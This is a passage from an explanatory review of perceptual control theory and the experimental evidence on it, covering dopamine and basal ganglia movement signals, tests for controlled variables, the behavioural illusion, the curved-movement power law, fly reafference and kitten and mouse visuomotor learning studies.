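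Each mouse stood unrestrained on a small platform with a light on its head, and a camera followed the light. A short tone sounded, and about two seconds later a spout delivered sugar water. The mouse moved towards the spout after the tone and moved again when the drink arrived. Of the 106 cells the researchers identified as probable dopamine cells, 97 had firing rates that correlated with velocity or acceleration. Different cells were tuned to movement up, down, left or right, and cells whose firing correlated with velocity were more often tuned to movement towards the opposite side from their own side of the brain. The researchers calculated the correlations over the whole session, including the long intervals between trials when the mouse moved spontaneously.

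To test whether the cells could cause movement, the researchers made them light-sensitive in another group of mice and switched them on with a laser. Short bursts made these mice move more than control mice. This matters because a correlation alone would be just as strong if the cells only received signals about movements that began elsewhere.

The result supports the specific claim about gain less strongly. Gain multiplies error, so a pure gain signal should not have moved a resting mouse that was already at its wanted velocity and so had no error. The mice may have had some error when the laser came on, but the researchers did not measure it. They also varied the rate of stimulation from 11 to 25 pulses a second and found no reliable effect on speed or distance. That was a weak test, because it included only four stimulated mice and three controls, and the laser activated cells with different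 preferred directions together.

The claim that nigral cells carry a reference value for position is hard to test because a good control loop keeps the perceptual signal close to the reference value. A cell carrying one signal will therefore fire in nearly the same way as a cell carrying the other. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to push the animal away from its chosen position. At first, the perceptual signal should change and the reference value should not, though a higher system may soon alter the reference value to compensate.

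In a newer study, *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, Ruan and Yin (2026) manipulated nigral output directly. They filmed mice reaching for drops of water and divided each reach into lifting, reaching, opening the paw, grasping, retracting and drinking. Average nigral activity rose during reaching, and rose further when the paw moved faster, whereas in the classic account output cells hold movement back and must pause to release it. Silencing the region suppressed or slowed the reaches. A pause of only 12.5 milliseconds could stop a reach under way, and a burst of the same length sped up the paw and changed its path without changing the order of the steps.

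These results are hard to reconcile with a gate that only opens or shuts, and they don't obviously fit a simple position command either. If the output specified where the paw should be, interrupting it for an eightieth of a second should deflect the paw briefly before the reach continues. Instead, the reach stopped altogether, which suggests that the interruption also affected whatever keeps the sequence going.

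In another laboratory, Báez-Cordero, Ortega-Romero and colleagues (2026) found related signals in rats, reported in *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output*. They trained the same animals to run for several metres and to move a forelimb by 3 to 10 centimetres. In both tasks, the firing rate of nigral cells rose or fell linearly with position and velocity. The cells rescaled their firing to each task, so the same rate could represent a few metres in one and a few centimetres in the other.

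This independent result strengthens the evidence that basal ganglia output varies continuously with movement. It also complicates Yin's scheme, which assigns velocity mainly to the striatum and dopamine cells and position to the output. A lower system receiving this rescaled signal would need other information to set the distance of a movement.

Other researchers have kept more of the classic account. In *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025) recorded detailed changes in the firing of single nigral cells as mice used their forelimbs. Different cells changed at different points in the task. They interpret pauses in firing as permission for particular movements and increases as suppression of others. Ruan and Yin report that activating the region made reaches faster without reducing success, and say that this contradicts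 a recent report that activation impairs reaching. Both sides accept that the signals are rich and change quickly, but they disagree about what the signals do to the brain regions that receive them.

### Movement or reward

Yin's interpretation of dopamine conflicts with a much more popular one. Wolfram Schultz and others found that dopamine cells fire in a burst when an animal receives an unexpected reward. As the animal learns that a cue predicts the reward, the burst moves to the cue. They concluded that the cells signal reward prediction error, the actual reward minus the expected one, which the brain could use to learn. The error in Powers's loop is instead the difference between a perception and a wanted value, and it drives action immediately.

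Barter and colleagues saw the same bursts after the tone and the drink, but their mice also moved at exactly those moments, and they argued that earlier studies had overlooked movement. When they replaced the drink with an unpleasant puff of air in three mice, the mice moved along different paths, but the cells' firing tracked their movements about as closely as before. Reward prediction error alone does not explain why a cell would fire more for leftward movement or track movements between trials.

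Movement could still explain the results of many of the earlier experiments that restrained the animals, because a restrained animal can still try to move. *A Head-Fixation System for Continuous Monitoring of Force Generated During Behavior* describes sensors that detect small changes in how a mouse pushes with its head and body while its head is clamped in place. Without such sensors, an experimenter could easily mistake brain activity related to the animal's effort to reach the reward for a signal about the reward's value.

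Defenders of the reward account can reply that the apparent movement signals are prediction errors tied to particular actions. A cell might fire before a leftward choice because the animal expects more reward from going left. Lee, Mattar and colleagues (2019), in *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons*, developed this explanation and tested it on dopamine cells in mice that connect to one part of the striatum. The explanation failed because choices towards the side opposite the recording affected the signals differently from reward prediction error. Movement direction explained the signals better. This supports Barter and colleagues on movement, but reward was a separate influence on the cells, so the finding is no reason to discard it.

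Reward prediction errors change how people move. Korbisch and Ahmed (2026), in *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement*, asked people to reach for targets that gave a reward with a probability of 0, 33, 66 or 100 per cent. People reached faster for targets more likely to give one. When they learned the outcome during the movement, an unexpected reward briefly sped up the arm and an unexpected lack of reward slowed it, in proportion to the size of the surprise. The experiment did not record dopamine, but if surprise changes speed, the firing of a cell that signals reward prediction error will often correlate with velocity even if the cell does not help control it.

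Because the older experiments overlooked movements, their evidence for reward prediction error is weaker. Reward also affects movement, which weakens some of the evidence against reward prediction error. Barter and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the earlier experiments, which varied the size and probability of rewards. They also recorded only from the pars compacta, and say that dopamine cells in the neighbouring ventral tegmental area might signal reward prediction error. The two accounts predict different firing when an animal makes the same movement, with the same force, for expected and surprising rewards. If dopamine only follows movement, the cells should fire the same way each time.

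## How experimenters find out what an organism is controlling

An observer can rarely tell what an action is for just by watching it. In *Doing Research on Purpose*, Marken (2014) gives the example of a chess move that one observer describes as moving a pawn and another as protecting the knight. If Powers is right, the player's purpose is to bring about a certain perception of the board, and an observer has to work out which one.

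Powers proposed the test for the controlled variable, which extends the push on the soldier's arm to cases where nobody yet knows what the organism is controlling.

1. Guess a variable that the organism might be controlling.
2. Calculate how far a disturbance would move that variable if the organism did nothing about it.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable actually moves.
4. If it moves about as far as calculated, drop the guess and try another. If it moves much less, find out what is opposing the disturbance.
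5. Check that the opposition comes from the organism's own actions, and that it stops when the organism can no longer sense the variable.

### Pulling on the knot

In the example of two people holding knotted rubber bands, if the bands are equally stretchy, the knot sits halfway between their hands. If the experimenter moves one end 10 cm to the left and the other person's hand stays still, the knot moves 5 cm. If the person instead moves their hand 9 cm to the right, the knot moves only half a centimetre. That is a tenth of the distance it would have moved if the hand had stayed still, so the knot's position is a good candidate for what the person is controlling.

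The same pull also shows that the person is not trying to keep their hand still, because it moved 9 cm, or to keep the bands at a fixed length, because the hands are now 19 cm further apart. The experimenter can then slide the paper under the bands. If the knot follows the dot, the person is controlling the distance between knot and dot rather than the knot's place on the table.

BluWiki's *Perceptual control theory/Demonstrations*, a collection of classroom exercises, describes several further checks. If the experimenter hides their own end of the bands, the person can still keep the knot in place, but if the experimenter hides the knot, the person cannot.

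In a version by Gary Cziko, the experimenter also ties a string to the band near their own hand. If they keep that hand still and pull the string, the other person's hand moves to compensate. If they hold the band still with the string and slide their hand along it, the other person does nothing. The rule that one hand mirrors the other predicted every earlier movement but fails in both of these cases. A rule about the knot predicts both correctly.

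The calculation in the second step has to include the physics of the object. A weight hanging from a spring is not a control system, even though it returns to its place after a push. While the push lasts, the weight moves exactly as far as the spring's stiffness allows. An experimenter who forgot the spring would see the weight move less than expected and wrongly conclude that something was controlling it.

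### Writing "hello" by accident

People seldom test one another this way, and their guesses about what someone is controlling can be badly wrong. In three studies by Willett and colleagues, most participants who watched someone control the knot failed to work out what the person was doing.

Mansell, Curtis and Zink (2019) demonstrated the mistake more strikingly in *Observers fail to detect that behavior is the control of perception*. They tested 164 people in pairs, each with an actor and a live observer. The actor used a mouse to keep a dot at the centre of a circle, a compensatory tracking task. The disturbance to the dot followed an upside-down version of the handwritten word "hello", so the mouse movements that cancelled it wrote the word the right way up, and the screen displayed their path.

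Most observers thought the experimenters had told the actor to write "hello". The actors said they had been keeping the dot in the circle and did not know they had written anything. Mansell told Medical Xpress (2019) that the two sets of answers contradicted each other almost completely. He concluded that therapists should help people become aware of what they are trying to control, because an outsider may not be able to tell.

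The observers' inference was sensible, however. A legible word almost never appears by accident, and this one appeared only because the researchers had hidden it in the disturbance. The experiment therefore shows that people can mistake a side effect for a purpose, but not how often they do so in ordinary life, and advice about therapy would need evidence from therapy itself. A second run with a different disturbance would have corrected the observers at once, because the word would have disappeared while the dot stayed in the circle.

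### The behavioural illusion

A scientist who measures stimuli and responses can make a similar mistake. Let the organism's output *o* affect the perceptual signal *p* through some function *f*, which describes the environment between them, and let a disturbance *d* add to the result:

p = f(o) + d

If control is good, *p* stays close to the reference value *r*. Then f(o) ≈ r − d, and therefore

o ≈ f⁻¹(r − d)

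The inverse function f⁻¹ gives the output that produces a required effect. So the relation between disturbance and output depends on the environment and only one property of the organism, its reference value. The table shows this relation for a reference value of zero in two environments.

| Disturbance d | Output when f(o) = 2o | Output when f(o) = o³ |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 4 | 2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
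| 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 | −4 | −2 |
| 27 | −13.5 | −3 |

An experimenter who treats *d* as the stimulus and *o* as the response will find a straight line in one environment and a cube-root curve in the other. The same animal could produce both results, even though the curve might suggest a nervous system that responds less and less to each increase in the stimulus. Powers called this the behavioural illusion.

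Rubber bands can demonstrate this too. Suppose that three equal bands meet at one knot, which sits at the average position of their three outer ends. If the experimenter moves two of the ends 1 cm to the left, a person holding the third has to move it 2 cm to the right to keep the knot still. If the person holds two ends and the experimenter moves the third 1 cm to the left, the person has to move both ends only 0.5 cm to the right. The person's "response" to a 1 cm movement is now a quarter as large, or half as large per centimetre if the movements of the experimenter's two ends are added together, although nothing about the person has changed.

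The formula is an approximation, and it is less accurate when the organism controls poorly. With f(o) = 2o and the proportional controller from the dark hallway, the output is o = G(r − d)/(1 + 2G). Each unit of disturbance changes the output by 0.498 at a gain of 100, by 0.495 at a gain of 50 and by 0.333 at a gain of 1. As in the hallway, the exact gain hardly affects the output once it is high, but a low gain makes a clear difference.

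The feedback also has to be negative. *Biology and Neuroscience*, from IAPCT, the association that promotes Powers's theory, describes an experiment in which Hershberger reversed the sign of the feedback and chicks ran away from their food.

"Illusion" is too strong a word if it suggests that the disturbance does not cause the action. A driver would not have turned the wheel if the wind had not blown. But the amount of turning depends mostly on the steering gear and the force of the wind, so it is a mistake to treat it as a measurement of the driver's nervous system.

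### Does the law of curved movement describe anything?

People slow down when they draw a tight bend. Fraser, Di Luca and Cook (2025), in *Biological kinematics*, trace this observation to the 1890s and its usual formula to 1983. The speed *V* is roughly proportional to R^(1/3), where *R* is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at that point. If the radius shrinks to an eighth, the speed halves. Researchers have found similar relations in walking, eye movements and crawling fly larvae, and many think this relation shows how the nervous system plans movement or how muscles and joints shape it.

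Marken and the psychologist Dennis Shaffer argued in 2017 that it reveals neither. Marken and Shaffer (2018), in *The power law as behavioral illusion*, defend the argument against two replies. Researchers calculate both speed and radius from the same measurements of the hand's velocity and acceleration, and the formulas combine to give

V = R^(1/3) × D^(1/3)

Here *D* is |ẋÿ − ẍẏ|, where one dot means velocity and two mean acceleration in each direction. Researchers normally compare *V* with *R* and leave out *D*. If *D* is unrelated to *R*, this analysis must give an exponent of one third. Marken and Shaffer concluded that the law is a result of the method of analysis.

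Zago and colleagues replied that *D* depends on speed and curvature. Suppose a hand moves around an ellipse at constant speed. Its speed does not depend on the radius, so the exponent is zero. The equation still holds, because *D* equals V³/R and rises in the bends by exactly enough to cancel the smaller radius. The equation is true of every smooth curved movement, whatever its exponent, so it cannot explain why the exponent for people's movements is near one third.

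This objection refutes the claim that the calculation forces the law, and Marken and Shaffer's own data support the objection. They asked a person to move a cursor in an ellipse while a computer disturbed the cursor. In a typical 30-second trial, the cursor's path had an exponent of 0.3, close to the usual value, but the mouse's path had an exponent of 0.05. If the calculation forced the result, the mouse should have followed the law as well. Marken and Shaffer answer that the exponent depends on the trajectory, but a trajectory includes its timing, which is what the law describes.

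The law held for the cursor, which the person was controlling, but not for the hand that moved it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an explanation based only on the hand's movement would miss the source of the pattern in this task.

Marken and Shaffer suggest that the person might be keeping the speed of their drawing looking steady. In a 1992 study by Paolo Viviani and Natale Stucchi, people watched a moving spot and pressed keys until its speed looked uniform. They settled on an exponent near one third, which meant that the spot looked steady when it was slowing down in the bends. Someone who keeps the speed of their drawing looking steady would therefore obey the law without intending to. The other critic, Taylor (2018), in *Comments on Marken and Shaffer*, also thought that the control of some perception probably explains the law, but complained that they had not pursued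 the idea. Marken and Shaffer agreed that it still needed a proper test.

In *Drawing ellipses in water*, Catavitello, Ivanenko and colleagues (2016) had ten people draw ellipses with an arm in an empty tank and in a full one, in varying order. When they drew freely on the bottom of the tank, the average exponent was 0.32 in air and 0.27 in water. Water resists fast movement more than slow movement, so it disturbs the pattern of speeds, and the change in the exponent means that people did not fully correct for it. If they control how steady the movement looks, they do so loosely. In *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin (2021) found the law in an arm built on Powers's hierarchy, although nobody had programmed the arm to plan a path. The law could therefore also be a by-product of control loops moving a real limb.

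Some published exponents are probably artefacts, though not for the reason Marken and Shaffer gave. Fraser and colleagues describe simulations in which an ellipse traced at constant speed appeared to follow the law once the researchers added 2 mm of random noise or applied a common smoothing filter. The exponent also varies with the shape, and is closer to one quarter in fly larvae. *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements during the drawing of memory-guided trajectories* (2025) reports that when people draw complex figures from memory without seeing the result, speed depends more steeply on curvature in the bends and levels off where the line is nearly straight. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the law's origin is still unknown.

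### Choosing between similar variables

A disturbance often changes several candidate variables together, and good control then holds all of them steady. In the tracking task, the obvious candidate is the vertical distance between target and cursor. But when the two are side by side, a person could instead be controlling the angle of the line that joins them, and every movement of the target disturbs both the distance and the angle.

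Marken tested whether people control the angle or the vertical distance by changing the horizontal gap between the marks, which changes the angle but not the distance. When the cursor is 1 cm too low, the line slopes by about 11 degrees if the marks are 5 cm apart, but by only 3 degrees if they are 20 cm apart. Someone who controls the angle therefore has a weaker signal at wide gaps, so the loop gain falls and tracking should get worse. Someone who controls the distance should track equally well at every gap.

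The person in this task cannot change the horizontal gap, so Marken could not just watch whether they resisted changes to it. Instead, he built a computer model of each hypothesis and compared the models with people. Two participants each tracked an easy and a difficult target for a minute at five gaps of up to 20 cm. Both participants did worse as the gap widened. The angle model accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in their performance across gaps, and the distance model for 51 per cent.

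The angle model still tracked much better than people did at every gap, and Marken had to add random noise to its output to match their performance. He also adjusted the distance model by assuming that people don't notice small distances and that this blind zone widens with the gap. With a separate blind-zone width for each of four gaps, the distance model matched people's overall scores as well as the angle model did. It was worse at reproducing the cursor's movements from moment to moment, because its cursor stayed at a constant distance from the target while people's cursors wandered around it.

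This is a good example of how to choose between variables that cannot be distinguished in ordinary tracking. The conclusion is less secure, because there were only two participants and one had Marken's initials. Wide gaps also force people to look back and forth, which could make their tracking weaker and more erratic whatever they control. The angle cannot be the whole answer either, since the line between the marks is vertical whenever one is directly above the other, however small the distance between them.

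### Catching a ball

The same problem arises outside the laboratory when a baseball player runs to catch a high ball. How the fielder sees the ball's image rise depends on where the fielder stands. If we ignore air resistance and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, a ball that leaves the bat at 20 metres a second upwards and 15 metres a second forwards lands 60 metres away after four seconds. The table gives the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from a fielder who stands still, which is the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up.

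| Time | Fielder at 50 m | Fielder at 60 m | Fielder at 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 seconds | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 seconds | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For a fielder in the right place, the value rises steadily, by a third every second. It rises faster and faster if the fielder is too close, and more and more slowly if the fielder is too far back. A fielder could therefore reach the ball by running so that the image neither speeds up nor slows down, a strategy called optical acceleration cancellation. In a rival account, the linear optical trajectory, fielders run so that the image follows a straight path across their view. Marken proposed that fielders control the velocity of the image.

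These accounts are hard to tell apart with an ordinary ball, because an image that moves at constant velocity has no acceleration and follows a straight line. An object that swerves makes a better test. Suppose the object swerves so that its image rises twice as fast, and then stops swerving. A fielder who controls acceleration has no error left to correct once the new speed is steady, but a fielder who controls velocity will run to restore the old speed.

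Shaffer, Marken and colleagues had people chase toy helicopters that flew unpredictable paths, and modeled the competing hypotheses on a computer. Marken and Shaffer report that velocity explained people's responses to the vertical motion better than acceleration did. They have since used the model to explain catches in other circumstances. It is a separate question whether any such strategy removes the need to predict where a ball will land.

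Wilson (2016), in *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory*, pointed out that Marken's model produces straight image paths while controlling velocity, but he thought the evidence favoured control of the path itself. Both accounts predict straight paths, so observing them cannot settle the question. A better test would speed up the image's upward and sideways motion in the same proportion. The path would stay straight, so only a fielder who controls velocity would have anything to correct.

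### Rats that keep their distance

When a rat protects its food from another rat, the thief provides the disturbance, so the experimenter doesn't have to. According to IAPCT, research in the journal *Animal Behaviour* showed that the defending rat is controlling its distance from the thief. Earlier accounts treated the defender's movements as responses triggered by stimuli.

A triggered dodge should look much the same each time, even when the thief changes its approach, and the distance between the animals should vary with the thief's speed and direction. If the rat controls the distance, its dodges should vary and the distance should stay fairly constant. A constant distance would not show what the rat perceives. It might be controlling the size of the other rat's image, the strength of its smell or the touch of its whiskers, all of which change as the animals move closer. Blocking one sense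 at a time would help experimenters find out which.

### Where the guesses come from

Wilson works in ecological psychology, a tradition that studies what animals can learn about their surroundings from patterns in light, sound and touch. He accepts Powers's basic point that behaviour is closed-loop control, but objects that PCT "has no theory of information" and so doesn't help researchers decide which variables an organism could be controlling. Without such a theory, he argues, they can keep trying variables until a model fits.

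Wilson's main example is the coordination of two rhythmic movements. People can move both hands symmetrically or in opposite phase, but when they speed up, the opposite pattern tends to switch to the symmetrical one. Marken had modelled an experiment in which people turned two flags by moving their hands. His model controlled the angle between the flags and produced both patterns but, as he acknowledged, not the switch. Wilson blamed the choice of controlled variable. In the model he prefers, people perceive the timing of the two movements through their relative direction, and this explains why one pattern is more stable.

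Marken replied beneath Wilson's article that PCT does not need a theory of information, and that researchers should judge theories by how well they account for data. He wrote that the equations limit what a model can do and that the search for controlled variables gives researchers a clear guide. He also challenged Wilson to show that the rival model could keep the flags symmetrical when the hands turning them moved asymmetrically. Another defender of PCT added that a general theory cannot specify the details of every task, and that modellers work out the relevant information case by case.

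The test for the controlled variable can reject a bad guess, but researchers need another way to come up with good ones. For catching a ball, they found candidates by working out how the ball's image moves, which is the kind of analysis Wilson recommends. To learn which of these patterns a fielder uses, they have to disturb them. As for the flags, Marken judged a theory by how well it accounts for the data, and by that standard his model failed to explain the switch.

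## Experiments that break or alter the link between movement and sensation

The test for the controlled variable disturbs a loop without changing its connections. Other experimenters have changed the connections, so that a movement has the wrong effect on the senses, has no effect, or is made by somebody else. Writers who hold that perception depends on movement cite these experiments more than any others.

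### The fly that could not stop turning

If a fly stands inside a drum lined with vertical stripes and the drum turns, the fly turns with it at nearly the same speed. This reflex keeps the view steady. Flies also turn freely on their own, even though the reflex should make this hard. When a fly turns left, the stripes sweep to the right across its eyes, just as they would if the drum had turned right, so the reflex should turn the fly back.

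Von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) took up this puzzle in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*. The usual question about reflexes is what movement a sensation causes. In their opening, which Hoffmann (2018) quotes, they asked instead what the nervous system does with reafference, the sensation that a movement causes.

The simplest answer would be that the reflex switches off during a voluntary turn. To test this, Mittelstaedt twisted a fly's head through 180 degrees about the long axis of its body and fixed it there, so that the stripes swept across its eyes the wrong way. With the reflex off, the fly should have turned and stopped as usual. Instead, once it began to turn in either direction, it circled without stopping. It behaved normally again when he put the head back. (The insect was the hoverfly *Eristalis* according to Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual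 Flight Orientation*, but a blowfly according to Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*.)

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain keeps a copy of each command to the muscles, the efference copy, and subtracts it from the sensory input. The remainder must come from the outside world, and it alone drives the reflex. The table follows Hershberger's worked example. Its values are in degrees per second, and movement of the stripes to the right is positive.

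| Situation | Stripe movement at the eyes | Efference copy | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drum turns right, fly stands still | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Fly turns left, head normal | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Fly turns left, head reversed | −1 | +1 | −2 |

In the last row, the remainder makes the fly turn further left, which increases the remainder again.

However, the fly would circle even without a copy, because the remainder in the last row would then be −1, which still drives the fly to the left. The experiment rules out a reflex that switches off, but it doesn't show that the brain subtracts anything. Heisenberg and Wolf recount that Mittelstaedt himself pointed this out in 1951. The fly's own urge to turn could add to the reflex.

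A little algebra shows how. Let *u* be the speed at which the fly would turn if it could see nothing, *v* its actual speed and *G* the strength of the reflex. In a stationary drum,

v = u − Gv

and therefore v = u/(1 + G). A reflex with a *G* of 9 would make the fly follow a moving drum at 90 per cent of the drum's speed. In a stationary drum, a command worth 90 degrees a second would still turn the fly at 9. The reflex slows the turn but can't prevent it. Reversing the head changes the minus sign to a plus, and if *G* is greater than 1, the fly turns faster and faster until its legs can do no more.

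The same sum can also be read as if the command sets a reference value, so that the fly's reflex works to keep the stripes sweeping past at 10 degrees a second instead of 0. Then v = 9(10 − v), which again gives 9 degrees a second, but now the reflex carries out the turn instead of resisting it. Hershberger and Powers both favour this account, in which reversing the head turns negative feedback into positive feedback. Powers, in *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory*, supports it with another of von Holst's observations. A fish can hold itself upright on its tail or lie on its side, and if something pushes it, its reflexes restore that unusual posture, not the normal one. Powers thought that von Holst had almost invented control theory, but had sent the remainder to higher centres as information about the world when it should go to the muscles as an error.

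Hershberger stresses that an efference copy removes the effects of the animal's own movement from the sensory signal, whereas a good control loop removes the effects of the outside world. Those effects then show up in the loop's output, as they did in the dark hallway. When someone watches an aircraft cross the sky, its image stays almost still on the retina, and the commands that turn the eyes reflect its motion. Similarly, a scanning tunnelling microscope holds an electric current steady by raising and lowering a needle over a surface, and the record of the needle's height is the picture of the surface.

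Hershberger concluded from this that the efference-copy hypothesis is "fatally flawed", which goes too far. Heisenberg and Wolf glued fruit flies to a device that measured their attempts to turn and moved the surrounding scene to match. During a brief burst of turning, a fly ignored scene movement in the direction that its own turn would cause, but reacted quickly and strongly to movement in the opposite direction. Simple addition does not predict that difference. In *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*, Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016) recorded signals related to the fly's own commands in nine types of cell that serve the reflex. In *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers*, Fischer and Schnell (2022) found that such signals reach only some of these cells when a fly turns away from a looming object. Flies therefore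 seem to have efference copies, although the experiment that made the idea famous did not show this.

Reafference can help or interfere, depending on the task. Fukutomi and Carlson describe African fish that emit weak electric pulses. A fish uses reafference to locate nearby objects by the way they distort its own pulse. When it attends to the pulses of other fish, its own pulse interferes, so its brain blocks it.

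The fly's circling is good evidence for a loop that steadies the view, which is relevant to the control claim. It also shows that sensation guides movement while the movement is under way, but nobody measured what the fly perceived.

### Prisms and wheelchairs

In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist Richard Held studied how people adapt to prisms that shift their view sideways. In a 1958 experiment with Alan Hein, people marked the apparent corners of a square before and after watching their own hand through a prism. Those who moved the hand themselves learned to correct for the shift, but those who kept it still or had it moved by the experimenter did not. Held and Bossom got the same result in 1961 when they compared people who walked around to people who were pushed in a wheelchair.

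In a less well-known follow-up, Held and Mikaelian let people drive the wheelchair themselves. They still failed to adapt, although they fully controlled where they went. Held concluded that adaptation requires making the movement that needs correcting, which in this case was walking.

Held explained adaptation by extending the idea of the efference copy. Muscles tire and limbs grow, so the brain has to keep relearning what each command does to the senses. Hershberger objects that the brain could learn this only from pure reafference, which is what the copy is meant to separate out. But the brain could instead average over many movements. If outside events are unrelated to the animal's commands, their effects cancel out over time, leaving the usual effect of each command.

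Other laboratories had trouble repeating Held's results. Several found as much adaptation when an experimenter moved the subject's hand as when the subject moved it, and two found some adaptation with no movement at all. A hand seen through a prism looks as if it is somewhere other than where it feels, whether or not it moves. By the late 1970s most researchers thought that moving the hand oneself helps adaptation but isn't necessary for it.

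### The kitten that was carried

Held and Hein's most famous experiment, published in 1963, tested whether an animal needs to move under its own power to learn to use its eyes. They reared ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a striped, lit enclosure for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness. A bar and pulleys connected this kitten to a small gondola that carried its partner through the same turns, so both saw much the same changing scene.

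Later, the kittens that had walked avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over an apparent drop. The carried kittens showed no sign of telling the deep side from the shallow one. They also did not put out their paws as they approached a surface.

In 1970 Hein and colleagues addressed the possibility that the carried kittens were just listless or afraid to move. They gave each kitten both kinds of experience, with one eye open while it walked and the other open while it was carried. The same kitten then passed the tests with the first eye and failed with the second. The deficit was also specific to the movement. Kittens that wore collars, and so never saw their own paws, stretched them out towards a surface but could not aim them. Hein adds that kittens cannot learn to guide a reach by sight until they can guide their walking by sight.

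The most damaging criticism came in 1988 from Walk and colleagues, who thought that carried kittens had little reason to pay attention. They gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one without walking, while kittens with similar exposure to light but little to attend to did not. The result rules out walking as a requirement but not movement in general, since the kittens watching the cars kept moving their heads.

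Different uses of vision also develop at different times. MacNeill, Myatt and colleagues (2021), in *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens*, kept kittens in total darkness until they were six weeks old. Within a day of first seeing light, they followed moving targets with their gaze and even struck at them, but their sharpness of vision took about three months to develop. A kitten's performance on a visual cliff is therefore weak evidence about its vision in general.

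Failing the cliff test might also mean that a kitten saw the drop but had not learned how to respond to it. The carousel experiment shows that moving itself through a scene helps a kitten learn to act on what it sees. It does not test the steering claim, because it changed the kittens' earlier experience rather than the loop during perception.

### Mice in a corridor they could not control

*Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (Attinger, 2018) reports a modern version in mice, which also examined the brain. The mice lived in darkness except for six two-hour sessions, in which pairs ran on floating balls, each mouse facing a virtual corridor. One mouse's running moved the walls in both corridors. Its partner saw the same movement and was free to run, but its running did not affect either corridor.

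This removes one weakness of the carousel, since neither group was carried and both ran about the same amount. The only planned difference was whether running and seeing went together.

Attinger and colleagues then coupled the corridor to every mouse's running and occasionally stopped the walls for one second. The stop drew responses from 38.3 per cent of 2,259 neurons in an upper layer of the visual cortex in nine mice whose earlier experience was coupled, and from 20.2 per cent of 2,104 in nine whose experience was uncoupled. When the same stop appeared in a recording while the mouse stood still, the neurons in the coupled mice as a group hardly reacted, whereas those in the uncoupled mice reacted about as much as they did to the live stop.

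The proposed mechanism is subtraction. Running excites such a neuron and the moving walls inhibit it, so the two inputs cancel when they match. If the walls stop while the mouse keeps running, the inhibition ends and the neuron fires. Experience with coupled running and seeing seems to set the balance between excitation and inhibition. The mechanism resembles the sum that von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed, except that the mouse has to learn it.

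A weaker response in the visual cortex does not mean that a mouse sees less. Widmer, O'Toole and colleagues (2022) tested behaviour more directly in *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*. They disabled NMDA receptors, which neurons need for many kinds of learning, only in the visual cortex and before the mice first saw light. All the mice then experienced the normal link between movement and vision. Later they trained for an hour a day for a week to steer down a virtual corridor for water. The six treated mice did not improve, and they failed to correct their course when the view suddenly swung by 30 degrees. Six untreated mice reared in the dark learned the task, as did 13 mice whose receptors were disabled in adulthood.

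In treated brains, responses to the stopped corridor were about as weak as in mice that had never had coupled experience. Like the kitten evidence, this concerns learning, and it suggests that the visual cortex has to learn the link early for the animal to pick up such skills later. But responses to plain moving stripes were weaker too, so poorer sight might explain some of the failure.

### Seeing through the skin

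In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues described a device that turned a television picture into touch. A blind person sat in a dentist's chair with a 20-by-20 grid of vibrators in its back that reproduced the light and dark parts of the picture. With practice, users could recognise objects such as a cup or a telephone.

Bach-y-Rita claimed that users felt patterns on their backs when the camera stood still or someone else moved it, but came to perceive objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. Such reports are more direct evidence about perception than a kitten's behaviour. However, the evidence was mostly reports from a few well-trained users, and moving the camera also gives a user more views. A fairer comparison would follow the design used with the mice and play one user's moving picture onto another user's back.

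In a much-repeated story, an experimenter worked the zoom lens without warning, and the user lurched backwards to avoid the looming object, although the vibrators were behind him. He plainly took the object to be in front of him, even though he had not caused the change he reacted to. If the story is accurate, the user needed to move the camera while learning to perceive objects at a distance, but not afterwards.

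Movement may not be enough either. In 2010 Joshua Siegle and William Warren gave people a light sensor on one finger and a single vibrator on the back, and asked them to judge the distance of a light by moving the arm. People told to attend to the light out in space got better with practice, while those told to attend to their arm and the vibration did not.

In the interview *Converging toward closed-loop perception* (Kim, 2023), Ahissar draws practical advice from his theory. He says a designer should put the camera on the finger, because the brain already has a loop that moves and senses with the finger. He says a camera on the head that drives a stimulator on the tongue would be very hard to use, because no existing loop joins the two. Yet Bach-y-Rita reported that his users managed with the same kind of split, moving the camera by hand and feeling the picture on their backs.

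### From useful movement to a theory of perception

In 1962 the psychologist James Gibson argued that touching is different from being touched. People who felt a biscuit cutter with their fingers named its shape about 95 per cent of the time. When someone pressed it into their palm, they were right about half the time. But when the experimenter turned the cutter on the still palm, they were right nearly three-quarters of the time, so much of the benefit came from the change in stimulation, regardless of who caused it. Gibson later wrote that, in vision, voluntary head movements might help to direct attention, "but passive movements should be sufficient." He therefore accepted what this report calls the movement claim but rejected the steering claim.

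In 2001, Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë argued that seeing is a way of exploring the world that relies on practical knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which movements change sensations. A sponge feels soft because of how it gives when someone squeezes it, not because of any single sensation in the fingers. In their view, sight works the same way, and the brain does not have to build a picture and then look at it.

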